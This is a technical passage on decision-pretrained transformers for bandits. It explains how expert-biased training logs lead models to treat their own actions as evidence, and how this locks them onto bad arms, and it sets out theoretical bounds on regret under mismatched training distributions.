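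This explains the resemblance to LCB. LCB also avoids arms with few pulls, but because their average rewards are uncertain. The two reasons usually lead to the same choice on an expert's log, but they lead to different choices on a long log from someone without an expert's knowledge. In the log of 114 pulls from the introduction to bandits, LCB wrongly chose B, with 100 pulls, over C, with four. If that log were twenty times as long with the same proportions and averages, LCB would give C a score of 0.51 and B a score of 0.48, and would correctly choose C. A model that takes C's small share as a sign of an expert's opinion would become more certain of B, because the longer the log, the harder it is to explain such a small share by chance.

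The formula also shows that the strength of the bias depends on how the data are generated. In Lee and colleagues' logs, the random frequencies stay fixed throughout a log and the expert weight is unknown, so an arm may be pulled often by chance. When two arms each have well over a tenth of the pulls, the evidence from their shares stops growing as the log gets longer, and the rewards can eventually outweigh it. Under Yang and Chen's policy, every additional pull counts fully as evidence. Expert bias of the same average size can therefore be a weak prior in one dataset and a nearly overwhelming one in another.

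The 0% condition comes closest to an adversarial test. In 34% of its logs, the best arm gets less than a tenth of the pulls, which DPT-Exp has learned to treat as evidence against an arm. But averaged across the logs, pull frequencies are uninformative rather than misleading. Lee and colleagues did not test DPT-Exp on logs that systematically favour a bad arm, where a counting rule would do worst, and they report no online test of it. The comparison is good evidence that expert-biased training produces a different decision rule, but it does not show how badly that rule can fail.

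### In what sense the correlation is spurious

Collecting more logs from the same expert would confirm the link between action counts and arm quality, so this is not the kind of spurious correlation that arises by coincidence and would disappear in a larger sample.

It can even be the better basis for a decision. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) analyses the rule of choosing the most frequently pulled arm in a finished log. If each of $N$ independent pulls falls on the best arm with probability $p$, and $p$ is more than one half, the expected loss of this rule is at most

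$$\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)^{N}$$

for rewards between 0 and 1. At $w = 0.8$, $p$ is 0.867 and the bound is already down to 0.02 after ten pulls. The guarantee for LCB shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. When $p$ falls below one half, the guarantee for counting disappears, because some worse arm may have more pulls, while LCB's guarantee remains.

The same analysis proves that no single setting of LCB's penalty is optimal in both situations. Choosing the setting requires knowing which kind of log it is, and a DPT learns this from its training data. Lee and colleagues present this as an advantage. They point out that it is less clear how to build the right amount of expert bias into Thompson sampling, and logs in offline reinforcement learning often mix expert and poor behaviour.

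This knowledge is about the expert rather than the arms, so it can fail when another policy chooses. When a random policy makes the first pull, the pulled arm is the best one only a third of the time, yet a model trained at $w = 0.8$ still gives it an 86.7% probability of being best before it receives the reward. The model's average loss is 1.85, compared with 1.10 for assigning equal probability to every arm.

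Calling the correlation "spurious" is fair if it means that the correlation depends on the logging policy and misleads once that policy changes, but not if it suggests that the model fit its training data incorrectly. To reveal the problem, a test has to use logs from a different policy or let the model choose actions in place of the expert. Held-out logs from the same expert will not reveal it, because counting actions works on those logs too.

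### False correlation in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning use "spurious correlation" for a different problem, in which a rarely tried action looks good by chance. Jin and colleagues trace it to the way a learner uses the same data twice, to estimate the rewards and to choose an arm. Let $\hat a$ be the arm with the highest average reward in the log, and let $\hat\mu$ stand for averages in the log and $\mu$ for true means. Then

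$$\mu_{a^*} - \mu_{\hat a} \;\le\; \left(\hat\mu_{\hat a} - \mu_{\hat a}\right) + \left(\mu_{a^*} - \hat\mu_{a^*}\right)$$

The bracket on the right, the error in the best arm's average, is zero in expectation because which arm is best does not depend on the log. The error in the chosen arm's average is positive in expectation because the learner tends to choose an arm whose average is too high. Suppose two arms both have a true mean of 0 and a noise variance of 1. If one has 100 pulls and the other has 1, the higher average exceeds the true mean by 0.40 in expectation. With 50 pulls each, it exceeds the true mean by only 0.08.

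Expert logs are especially likely to mislead the empirical-mean rule, which picks the arm with the highest average reward, because they contain so few pulls of the other arms. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* gives an example in which the best arm always pays 1/2 and every other arm pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If ten bad arms have been pulled once each, there is a 94% chance that at least one of them has an average of 1, in which case the rule chooses a bad arm. Choosing the most-pulled arm would give the right answer here, because the expert mostly pulled the best one.

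The two kinds of correlation lead to opposite errors. A model that relies on action counts overvalues arms that were pulled often, while false correlation causes a learner to overvalue arms that were pulled rarely. False correlation disappears once every arm has enough pulls, but the counting error can persist however many rewards are observed. False correlation can also arise in a single task with a single log, whereas a model learns to rely on counts only from many tasks in which experts already knew the best arm.

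The usual remedy for false correlation is pessimism, and its simplest example is LCB. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces LCB as a response to limited coverage and to the mismatch between the logged and desired action distributions. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes pessimism as staying within the current data distribution, in contrast to the optimism that drives exploration. Staying close to the data does not correct a model that already follows the expert's action counts, because it also favors the arm the expert chose most often.

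*Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021; also listed as *False Correlation Reduction*) presents SCORE, a pessimistic method for problems with too many states and actions to count how often each combination occurs. SCORE trains several neural networks to estimate values, treats their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty, and subtracts a multiple of it from the estimates. It also penalises the policy for departing from the logged actions, and gradually reduces this penalty during training.

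Deng and colleagues compared SCORE with eight other methods on 15 datasets from three simulated robots, repeating each run with five random seeds. SCORE performed best on all four overall measures. When they removed the imitation penalty, the uncertainty estimates on a narrow dataset from one of the robots rose sharply and then fluctuated wildly. The pessimism therefore needed some imitation to work, but they phased out the penalty so that it would not bias the final policy towards the logging policy. Ordinary DPT training on expert logs has no such schedule, and the expert's choices continue to predict the label until training ends.

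## What happens when the model's own choices enter its context

A DPT deployed online has to choose its first arm without any information. If every arm was equally likely to be the best in training, this choice is random. The action then enters the context together with its reward. In expert-biased training logs, however, the first action came from an expert who usually pulled the best arm. A model that has learned to treat the expert's choices as evidence of which arm is best will treat its own random choice as evidence too.

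### Observation and intervention

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the error with a self-driving car trained on recordings of human drivers. The drivers know the weather forecast and slow down when the road may be icy, even if they can't see any ice. In the recordings, a high speed is therefore good evidence that the road is clear. The car has no forecast, so its own high speed is not evidence of a clear road, but a model trained on the recordings could still infer from it that there is no ice.

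Causal inference distinguishes observing an action from intervening to set it. If we observe a driver going fast, we can infer something about the driver's reasons, including the forecast. If someone sets the speed without knowing the forecast, we can use the speed to infer only what happens afterwards. The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action set this way.

In the posterior over tasks, the difference comes down to the action factor, the probability that the expert would have chosen these arms in each task. It belongs in the posterior for an expert's log. If the model chose the arms itself, the factor cancels, as it does for any unconfounded log, and the correct posterior after $n$ rounds is

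$$P(\tau \mid \mathrm{do}(a_{1:n}), r_{1:n}) \;\propto\; T(\tau) \prod_i R_\tau(r_i \mid a_i)$$

A context the model generates itself is always unconfounded, because the model picks each arm based only on that context. This holds even if every log in its training set was confounded.

Ortega and colleagues use "delusions" to mean errors caused by using the wrong posterior. In their example of the prize and the frog, an imitator that picks a box at random and mistakes its own choice for the expert's becomes certain that the box contains the prize. An agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. Treating the action as an intervention corrects the error, but this requires knowing the causal order, because if the choice of box had determined where the prize went, the agent could infer the prize's location from the choice alone.

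Thompson sampling and UCB avoid this mistake because neither models how the arms were chosen. Ortega and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning normally treats the agent's actions as given from outside, which leads to the correct posterior. The problem arises when a sequence model learns from actions and rewards as parts of one record. *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) describes the same mismatch in agents with several interacting modules. If hidden factors influenced both the actions and their observed outcomes, a model can accurately predict what followed each action in its data and still be wrong about what the action causes.

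### How the first arm locks in

An ideal predictor for expert logs is a model that fits those logs perfectly. In the three-armed bandit with $w = 0.8$, each pull multiplies this predictor's odds in favour of the pulled arm by 13.

Ignore the rewards at first, and suppose that the random opening pull falls on B. The predictor then gives B a probability of 13/15, or 87%, of being the best arm. A DPT in online deployment samples its action from these probabilities, so it repeats B 87% of the time. After two pulls of B the probability is 169/171, and after $n$ pulls it is $13^n/(13^n + 2)$. The probability of never leaving B is the product of all these terms:

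$$\frac{13}{15} \times \frac{169}{171} \times \frac{2197}{2199} \times \cdots \approx 0.86$$

In about 86% of runs, the model therefore pulls its first arm forever. In the other runs, it eventually settles on one arm too. Because the predictor ignores the rewards, the arm it settles on is the best one only a third of the time in both cases. If the arms' mean rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected regret is 0.25 per round, the same as for choosing at random in every round.

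### Whether rewards can correct the error

A real model also reads the rewards, and one might expect poor rewards to drive it to another arm. To give the rewards the best possible chance, suppose that they have already revealed B's mean exactly, and that it is 0.2. The means of A and C are still unknown and uniform between 0 and 1. B is the best arm only if both of them are below 0.2, which has a probability of 0.2², or 4%. But after two pulls the confounded predictor gives B a probability of

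$$\frac{0.04 \times 13^2}{0.04 \times 13^2 + 0.96} \approx 0.88$$

The table shows how its probability for B grows with the number of consecutive pulls.

| Pulls of B so far | Predictor ignores rewards | Predictor knows B's mean is 0.2 | Correct probability if B's mean is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 87% | 35% | 4% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 88% | 4% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 99% | 4% |

The pulls outweigh the rewards because B's rewards carry information only about B. Before any evidence, the odds that B is the best arm are 1 to 2. Learning that its mean is 0.2 lowers them by a factor of 12, to 1 to 24, and further rewards from B cannot lower them any more. Each pull of B multiplies the predictor's odds by 13, so a single pull more than cancels this reduction. The same happens with a worse arm, but it takes more pulls. If B's mean were 0.05, its true chance of being best would be 0.25%,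 but the predictor would give it 85% after three pulls.

The predictor can get more evidence against B only by pulling A or C, which it does less and less often. Even if the first pull reveals B's mean, the predictor keeps choosing B forever in about 30% of runs. Thompson sampling with the same information would choose B only 4% of the time in the next round.

The predictor's probabilities are correct for the logs it was trained on. In those logs, an expert who pulls an arm with a mean of 0.2 twice in a row usually does so because the other arms are even worse.

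A weaker expert bias makes this lock-in much less likely. At $w = 0.2$, each pull multiplies the odds by only 1.75. The predictor would give B a probability of 7% after one pull and more than one half only after six consecutive pulls. By then it would almost certainly have tried the other arms.

### When one arm's rewards can identify the task

In some bandits, the rewards from a single arm are enough to tell whether it is the best, given enough pulls. Ortega and colleagues use one such bandit with five arms, in which the best arm pays out 75% of the time and every other arm 25%. Their expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, and the imitator samples its next action from its prediction of what the expert would do.

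They printed three runs of twenty rounds for each way of treating past actions, with arm 1 as the best arm. When past actions counted as observations, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and arm 4 once in one run, and got only five payouts. In another run it mostly pulled arm 2, and in the third it found arm 1. When past actions counted as interventions, the model was mostly pulling arm 1 by the end of all three runs.

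Three runs only illustrate the lock-in, but it follows from the probabilities. Each pull multiplies the odds that the pulled arm is the best, relative to any one other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm doesn't pay out, the odds are divided by 0.75/0.25 = 3. A failed pull therefore still doubles the odds, so no series of failures can lower the probability that the imitator assigns to an arm it keeps pulling.

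More generally, let the expert pull the best arm with probability $p$ and each other arm with probability $q$, and let the feedback on an arm be correct with probability $c$. A failed pull counts against the arm only if

$$\frac{c}{1-c} > \frac{p}{q}$$

With this expert, the feedback has to be correct more than six times out of seven, or about 86% of the time. If the imitator is almost certain of a wrong arm and tries the other arms as rarely as the expert would, the average change in the odds switches sign at exactly the same threshold. Below it, the imitator becomes surer of the wrong arm over time, and above it, the imitator eventually abandons that arm.

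Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, found such a sharp transition when they varied the error rates of the expert and the feedback in this bandit, running 100 trials of 2,000 rounds for each setting. An imitator that treated its own pulls as the expert's matched the expert in some settings, but in others it repeated its first arm indefinitely and was right only a fifth of the time. A small change in either error rate could switch it from one outcome to the other. An imitator that used the correct posterior matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Both imitators computed their posteriors exactly, so poor training cannot explain the failures.

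Vuorio and colleagues varied the same two sources of randomness and found, consistent with this, that the confounded imitator matched the expert only if the expert's choices were noisier than the environment. This fits Ortega and colleagues' point that the expert's hidden knowledge matters little where the observations identify the task. Researchers usually test DPTs on bandits whose arms have independent, unknown means. These bandits provide no such observations, since one arm's rewards can never reveal whether another arm is better.

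### From the ideal predictor to a trained network

A trained network only approximates the ideal predictor, and the approximation may be poor after a long series of the network's own bad pulls. At $w = 0.8$, the expert opens with five pulls of the same inferior arm in about one log in 380,000, so a training set of 100,000 logs would probably contain no example. It would contain some logs in which one arm keeps giving poor rewards, because all three means are below 0.2 in 0.8% of tasks. But in nearly all of those logs the repeated arm is the label, so the network learns to stay with it. After its own bad pulls, the network could do better or worse than the ideal predictor, depending on how it generalises from these few examples.

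The model would do worse if it had learned to ignore the rewards after the first few rounds, which would barely increase its training loss. It would do better if it gave each additional pull less weight than the expert's policy implies, because the evidence from repeated pulls would then level off and poor rewards could still outweigh it.

The best evidence comes from Vuorio and colleagues, who trained a recurrent neural network to imitate the expert in Ortega and colleagues' five-armed bandit. Such a network reads a sequence one step at a time. They generated new expert data for every update to rule out overfitting to a small dataset, and averaged the results over ten training runs with episodes of 100 rounds. On the expert's trajectories, the network's probability of choosing the best arm closely followed that of the ideal confounded predictor. When the network chose the arms itself, it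 again followed the ideal predictor, and both did much worse than the expert.

A network can therefore fully learn this error, at least on a small problem with unlimited data. The result doesn't transfer directly to DPT, because DPT predicts the best arm instead of the expert's next action and learns from tasks with many possible mean rewards.

### Causal confusion in imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and cars to copy experts have long observed a similar problem, in which a policy repeats its previous action. The simplest training method, behavioural cloning, fits a model to predict the expert's action from what the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an influential explanation of the problem, using the example of a car trained on images that include the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver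 brakes. Since drivers usually brake for more than a moment, the light predicts braking very well. The trained model brakes only when the light is on, so it fails to brake for pedestrians when it drives by itself. A model trained on images without the dashboard drives better.

De Haan and colleagues tested this on a car-on-a-hill problem, a simulated hopping robot and several Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations but gave one network in each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input. All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. However, the networks with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward or never reached it. In Pong, the extra input lowered the prediction error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

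They also reproduce another group's results from the video game GTA V, where a driving model that received the car's past positions predicted expert behaviour better than one without them. When the models drove, the one with past positions covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The number of collisions varied widely, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but this model did worse on every measure of driving.

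*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the version with past actions the "copycat problem". More recent work includes *GABRIL* (2025), which uses recordings of where humans look to keep a model from relying on irrelevant parts of an image.

Causal confusion resembles lock-in in that a past action predicts the label well as long as the expert is in control, and held-out expert data hide the problem. But the brake light adds no information that the model needs for driving, since the pedestrian is visible too. In an expert-biased bandit, the expert's actions carry information about the task that the rewards may not contain. The bandit also has no equivalent of covering the dashboard, because a model that cannot see which arm was pulled cannot assign the reward to an arm.

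In *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues dispute that the 2019 experiments involved a causal problem. They found no true confounder, because the learner could observe every relevant variable. With unlimited data, a flexible enough model and demonstrations of every situation, behavioural cloning would recover the expert's policy. They therefore attribute the failures to limited data or limited models, and say the failures were made worse because the model's actions influence its later inputs. But they agree that a hidden cause would harm performance even with infinite data. An expert-biased bandit has such a cause, so their objection does not apply to it.

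### Compounding errors

The usual explanation for failures of behavioural cloning is that small errors compound. A cloned policy makes a mistake, which leads to a situation that the expert rarely demonstrated, where another mistake is more likely. Spencer and colleagues restate the standard result that if the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step, its total errors over $T$ steps can grow as $T^2\epsilon$. The growth can be limited to $T\epsilon$ if an expert can label the situations that the learner actually reaches. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, $T^2\epsilon$ is 10 errors and $T\epsilon$ is 0.1.

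Both bounds are zero when $\epsilon$ is zero, so a perfect copy of the expert's policy has no errors to compound. But the ideal predictor in the bandit fits its training distribution perfectly and still locks onto bad arms, so compounding errors don't cause its failure. Ortega and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that when the expert acts on a hidden variable, the bias remains no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it receives.

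Compounding errors also differ from the bandit problem in what changes between training and deployment. Compounding errors give the model unfamiliar inputs but leave the right answer to each input the same, while in the bandit the right answer changes. For two pulls of an arm whose mean is known to be 0.2, the right answer is 88% if an expert chose the arm and 4% if the model did. Training on more expert logs would only reinforce the 88% answer.

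### Experts with hidden information

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an exact criterion, applied to a causal diagram, for when a learner can imitate an expert who knows more than it does. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) addresses the same question for learners that take several actions in a row.

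Swamy and colleagues study the case closest to the bandit, where the hidden information stays fixed throughout an episode and the outcomes gradually reveal it. They prove that training on the learner's own trajectories can eventually match the expert's average reward if the learner can recover from its early mistakes. When the learner trains only on expert logs, their bound on the loss adds up all errors from the start of the episode, and they show that the loss is that large in some problems. Such a learner may therefore never catch up with the expert after a bad start, even if its errors on the expert's trajectories shrink to zero.

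More recent work separates hidden causes that the expert could observe from those the expert could not. In an example from *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), airline staff set prices using knowledge of seasonal patterns and events that the dataset does not contain. Operating costs also affect the prices, but they are missing from the dataset and the staff don't know them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes using the history to infer what the expert knew, and attributes "causal delusions" to causes that the expert could not observe. Ortega and colleagues use the term differently, for delusions that come from information the expert did have. Inferring that information from the history is safe if the outcomes reveal it, but an inference that relies on the expert's actions will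 fail once the learner's own actions replace them.

### A mismatch without hidden information

A model's own choices can cause problems even if its training logs are unconfounded. *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) considers training histories from a fixed rule $f$ that chooses actions using only the recorded history. Training minimises the average loss over histories that $f$ produces. In deployment, the trained transformer produces the histories, so the loss that matters is an average over a different distribution. Nobody can generate these histories before training, because they depend on the trained parameters. Wang, Pan and colleagues therefore add histories from the partly trained model to the training data.

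Here the correct answer for any history is the same in training and deployment, so the risk is that the model fits poorly on histories that are rare or absent under $f$.

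## What theory guarantees when the data are narrow but unconfounded

A model trained on unconfounded logs can still make mistakes in contexts that those logs hardly covered. Theoretical work has tried to bound the resulting loss of reward.

### A bound on the lost reward

Lin and colleagues compare the trained model with a target algorithm, which gives each arm the average probability that the labels give it after the same history. For DPT, whose labels are the best arms, the target is Thompson sampling. For Algorithm Distillation, it is the algorithm that produced the logs. Let $V$ stand for the expected total reward over $T$ rounds. Their Theorem 6 states that, for rewards between −1 and 1,

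$$\left|V_{\text{model}} - V_{\text{target}}\right| \;\le\; c\,T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}} \left( \sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon} \right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $c$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of logged trajectories, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the distribution ratio, which measures how far the target's trajectories lie from the logged ones. The expression in brackets is the estimation error. In it, $\mathcal{N}$ counts the meaningfully different algorithms that the network could represent, so a larger network needs more data. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how far the best of these algorithms is from the target. More logs shrink the estimation error until only $\varepsilon$ remains.

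For linear bandits with a normal prior, Lin and colleagues construct a transformer that closely approximates Thompson sampling, which shows that $\varepsilon$ can be small. The number of layers grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$. They also extend the theorem to approximate DPT, whose labels are estimates of the best arm, by adding a term inside the brackets for the difference between the distribution of these estimates and the true posterior given the complete log.

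The proof starts from a standard fact about maximum likelihood: with enough logs, the trained model gives nearly the same probabilities as the target, on average over histories that the logging policy produces. But the model's reward depends on the histories that arise when it acts, which should resemble the target's. The proof therefore reweights each logged history by how much more often the target would produce it than the logging policy does, which brings in the distribution ratio through the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal{R}}$. It then converts differences in probability into differences in reward. A different choice in one round can affect all later rounds, so it can change total reward by an amount proportional to $T$. Summing these changes over $T$ rounds gives the factor $T^2$.

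### Computing the distribution ratio

The ratio compares the probabilities that the two rules give to the same actions:

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{target}}(a_t \mid D_{t-1})}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_t \mid D_{t-1})}\right]$$

The expectation is over the tasks and the histories the target produces in them. The reward probabilities cancel because they are the same under both rules. If the target and the logging policy are the same algorithm, every factor is 1, so the ratio is 1, its lowest possible value.

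Suppose the target is deterministic, so it gives one arm a probability of 1 in each round, and the logging policy picks uniformly among $K$ arms. Each factor is then $1/(1/K) = K$, and the product over $T$ rounds is $K^T$. With three arms and ten rounds, this is 59,049, which is also the average number of random logs needed to find one that matches the target's ten pulls in order.

The ratio is smaller if the target still spreads its probability across arms. If it gives arm $a$ probability $p_a$ in every round, each round of uniform logs contributes an average factor of $K\sum_a p_a^2$. In the 114-pull log that introduced the bandit algorithms, Thompson sampling gave the three arms probabilities of about 1%, 24% and 75%, which make the factor 1.86 instead of 3. Over 100 rounds, the ratio would still be about $10^{27}$.

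The next table shows how the ratio depends on the logs, assuming five arms, 200 rounds and a target that pulls the same arm in every round.

| Training logs | Distribution ratio |
|---|---|
| All logs come from the target | 1 |
| 10% of logs come entirely from the target, the rest are uniform | at most 10 |
| Every pull has a 10% chance of following the target and is otherwise uniform | about $4 \times 10^{110}$ |
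| All pulls are uniform | about $6 \times 10^{139}$ |
| 80% of pulls go to another arm, 5% to the target's | about $2 \times 10^{260}$ |
| No log contains the target's arm | infinite |

The cap of 10 holds for any target. If a fraction $q$ of the logs are whole target trajectories, then every history is at least $q$ times as likely in the logs as under the target. The ratio of a history's probability under the target to its probability in the logs is therefore at most $1/q$, and so is the average ratio. Mixing single pulls does not guarantee this cap, because a log would have to match the target 200 times in a row.

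The estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so keeping the same guarantee at a ratio of 10 takes about ten times as many logs as at a ratio of 1. With uniform logs, it would take about $10^{139}$ times as many. Narrow logs make this worse even though nothing in them is confounded, as the row with 80% of pulls on another arm shows.

### A simulation with mismatched logs

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the ratio on bandits with five arms, 200 rounds and rewards of 0 or 1. They trained each transformer on 100,000 logs, always with the best arm as the label. The logs mixed Thompson sampling with uniformly random play, and the share of Thompson sampling was 0%, 10%, 50% or 100%. The ratio is therefore 1 at a share of 100%, at most 2 at 50%, and at most 10 at 10%. At 0%, it can grow exponentially with the number of rounds. They repeated the simulation 500 times.

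A larger ratio led to higher regret. None of these logging policies had access to the task, so the ideal predictor was Thompson sampling in every case, and the extra regret must come from an imperfect fit. But the model trained only on random play imitated Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds, which Lin and colleagues note is better than their theory predicts. For a deterministic target, the ratio after 30 rounds would already be about $10^{21}$.

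A likely explanation is that Thompson sampling also spreads its pulls widely at the start, so its early contexts look much like random ones. Later it settles on one arm and produces contexts that almost never occur under random play. In 200 random pulls, each of five arms gets about 40 pulls, with a standard deviation of less than 6, so a context with 150 pulls of one arm is about 19 standard deviations above the mean.

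### What the bound leaves open

Wang and colleagues point out that an exponentially large ratio makes the bound vacuous. The bound then allows a loss larger than the total available reward. But an upper bound does not prove that the model will fail, and the simulation with random logs shows that the model can do much better than the bound.

The bound is very loose even when the logs match the target perfectly. If every unspecified constant is 1, the formula for $\log \mathcal{N}$ gives at least 262,000 for the network in these simulations. With 100,000 logs, 200 rounds and a ratio of 1, the theorem then allows a loss of about 65,000, although the loss cannot exceed 200 when rewards are 0 or 1. Yet when Lin and colleagues trained this network to imitate UCB from UCB's own logs, its regret curve matched UCB's exactly. The theorem is much more useful for showing how the guarantee changes with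 the logs than for predicting a particular model's regret.

The theorem also does not cover expert-biased logs, because Lin and colleagues define the logging algorithm as a rule that maps the recorded history to probabilities for the next action. Such a rule cannot use hidden knowledge of the task.

The same proof would probably work for a logging policy that sees the task, but the target would change. Averaging the labels after each history would give the ideal predictor for expert logs, which locks onto bad arms when it chooses the arms itself. A small estimation error would mean that the model closely follows this predictor, and more logs would bring it closer still.

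### When the tasks change

Theorem 6 assumes that the test tasks come from the same distribution as the training tasks. In early experiments, Lin and colleagues found that their trained transformers did not generalise well to different reward distributions or to more rounds than in training. Their constructions show that a transformer could approximate Thompson sampling on every input, but training only teaches the model to do so on inputs like those in the logs.

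Lee and colleagues allow for task shift in their Corollary 6.2, under the condition that no task is more than $C$ times as likely at test as in training. The reason this helps is short. Write $T_{\text{train}}(\tau)$ and $T_{\text{test}}(\tau)$ for the probabilities of task $\tau$. Expected regret in a task is never negative, so

$$\sum_\tau T_{\text{test}}(\tau)\,\text{regret}(\tau) \;\le\; C \sum_\tau T_{\text{train}}(\tau)\,\text{regret}(\tau)$$

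Average regret on the test tasks is therefore at most $C$ times the average on the training tasks. For continuous tasks, the same argument works with densities instead of probabilities.

Suppose the training tasks have five arms with means drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while every arm in the test tasks has a mean below 0.5. About one in 32 training tasks has all five means below 0.5, so $C$ is 32. A model with an average regret of 10 in training could then have an average regret of up to 320 at test, if all its training regret came from those tasks.

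If a test task could never occur in training, $C$ is infinite and the corollary gives no guarantee. This happens, for example, when the reward noise has a standard deviation of 0.3 in every training task and 0.5 at test. Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that DPT handled changed noise levels about as well as Thompson sampling. As with the distribution ratio, an infinite value removes the guarantee but does not imply that the model will fail.

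$C$ also measures only the change in tasks. According to Wang and colleagues, the theoretical results for DPT directly assume that the trained transformer has learned the optimal decision function. The corollary therefore leaves out the errors a model makes on contexts that were rare in its logs, which the distribution ratio measures.

### Training loss and deployment loss

Wang and colleagues describe the same difficulty without a ratio. Write $\ell$ for the prediction loss. Training reduces its expected value on histories from the logging rule $f$:

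$$L_f(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{D \sim f}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(M(D_{t-1}),\, a^*\big)\right]$$

In deployment, the model's own histories take their place:

$$L(M) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{D \sim M}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(M(D_{t-1}),\, a^*\big)\right]$$

Only $L$ bounds regret. If the model gives the best arm a probability of $p$, it picks another arm with probability $1-p$, and each such pick adds at most $\Delta_{\max}$ to the regret, where $\Delta_{\max}$ is the gap between the best and worst arms. Since $1 - p \le -\log p$, the expected regret in that round is at most $\Delta_{\max}$ times the log-likelihood loss. For example, if $p = 0.75$, the model picks another arm 25% of the time and its loss is 0.29. Summing over the model's own histories gives a bound on total regret, whereas a low loss on histories from $f$ does not.

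Their Proposition 3.2 bounds the difference between the two losses. When all training histories come from $f$, the deployment loss is at most the training loss, plus terms that shrink with more data, plus a term proportional to

$$T\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[W_1\big(\text{histories from } f,\ \text{histories from } M\big)\right]$$

$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that would turn histories from $f$ into histories from the model. Unlike the distribution ratio, it stays finite for bounded actions and rewards, even if $f$ never pulls an arm that the model does. But the proposition requires a loss that is bounded and changes gradually with its inputs. The log-likelihood loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, so it meets these conditions only if the model's probabilities stay above some fixed positive value.

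Proposition 4.1 shows that a perfect learner loses nothing by training on the wrong histories, even though more data does not shrink the Wasserstein term. The function that gives the best possible prediction after each individual history minimises the expected loss on histories from any rule $f$, because changing the rule changes how often each history occurs but not which prediction is best for it. The same function therefore minimises both $L_f$ and $L$. This argument, like that for Proposition 6.4 of Lee and colleagues, requires action probabilities that do not vary with the task.

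The ideal function minimises the training loss, but other functions may minimise it too. Two models can have the same training loss and still differ completely on histories that $f$ never produces, and the proposition does not imply that training will select the one that is correct on those histories. Narrow logs can therefore leave some predictions undetermined even with unlimited data.

Wang and colleagues also compared training histories from UCB, from a rule they designed and from an equal mixture of the two. On multi-armed bandits, all three led to similar final performance, as the proposition would suggest. But this is a weak test because the models also trained on histories they generated themselves.

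### Good predictions without exploration

The ideal predictor does not always make good decisions, and whether it explores depends on the loss. With the log-likelihood loss and a fixed set of arms, it outputs the posterior probability that each arm is best. With a squared loss, which suits continuous actions such as prices, it outputs the posterior average of the best action. In some linear bandit and pricing problems, the ideal predictor under squared loss has regret that grows linearly with $T$ in every task (Proposition 4.3).

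An invented pricing problem shows how this can happen. A seller knows that expected sales at price $p$ are either $28 - 7p$ or $18 - 3p$, with equal probability. The best price is 2 under the first formula and 3 under the second, so the prediction of the best price with the lowest expected squared error is 2.5. At that price, both formulas give expected sales of 10.5. If the noise is also the same under both, sales at 2.5 carry no information about which formula is true, so the prediction stays at 2.5 forever. A seller who follows it loses 1.75 in expected revenue every round if the best price is 2, and 0.75 if it is 3.

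Better training would not help, because 2.5 is the best prediction given what the seller has observed. The problem is that the predictor never tries a price that would distinguish the two formulas.

If the seller could charge only 2 or 3, a DPT would choose each price with probability one half. At a price of 2, expected sales are 14 under one formula and 12 under the other, and at a price of 3 they are 7 and 9. Sales at either price would therefore help show which formula is correct, and the probabilities would shift towards the right price. Wang and colleagues give the same explanation for why discrete arms avoid the problem: the model explores by sampling from its output distribution. This works only if the distribution is roughly right, and it is not for a model that has settled on one arm after training on expert-biased logs.

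Even with a squared loss, Wang and colleagues saw no linear regret in their experiments. They suggest that a trained network behaves like the ideal predictor plus some random error, and that this error does the exploring. Proposition 4.4 makes the idea precise for a finite set of $k$ possible tasks. It assumes that the network earns at most $\Delta_{\text{exploit}}$ less per round than the ideal predictor would after the same history, and that every action it takes provides on average at least $\Delta_{\text{explore}}$ nats of evidence for the true task over any other. Its regret is then at most of the order

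$$\Delta_{\text{exploit}}\, T + \frac{\log k}{\Delta_{\text{explore}}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors in $T$. The left-hand term is the price of the network's errors, and the other is the regret from the period in which it is still finding out which task it faces.

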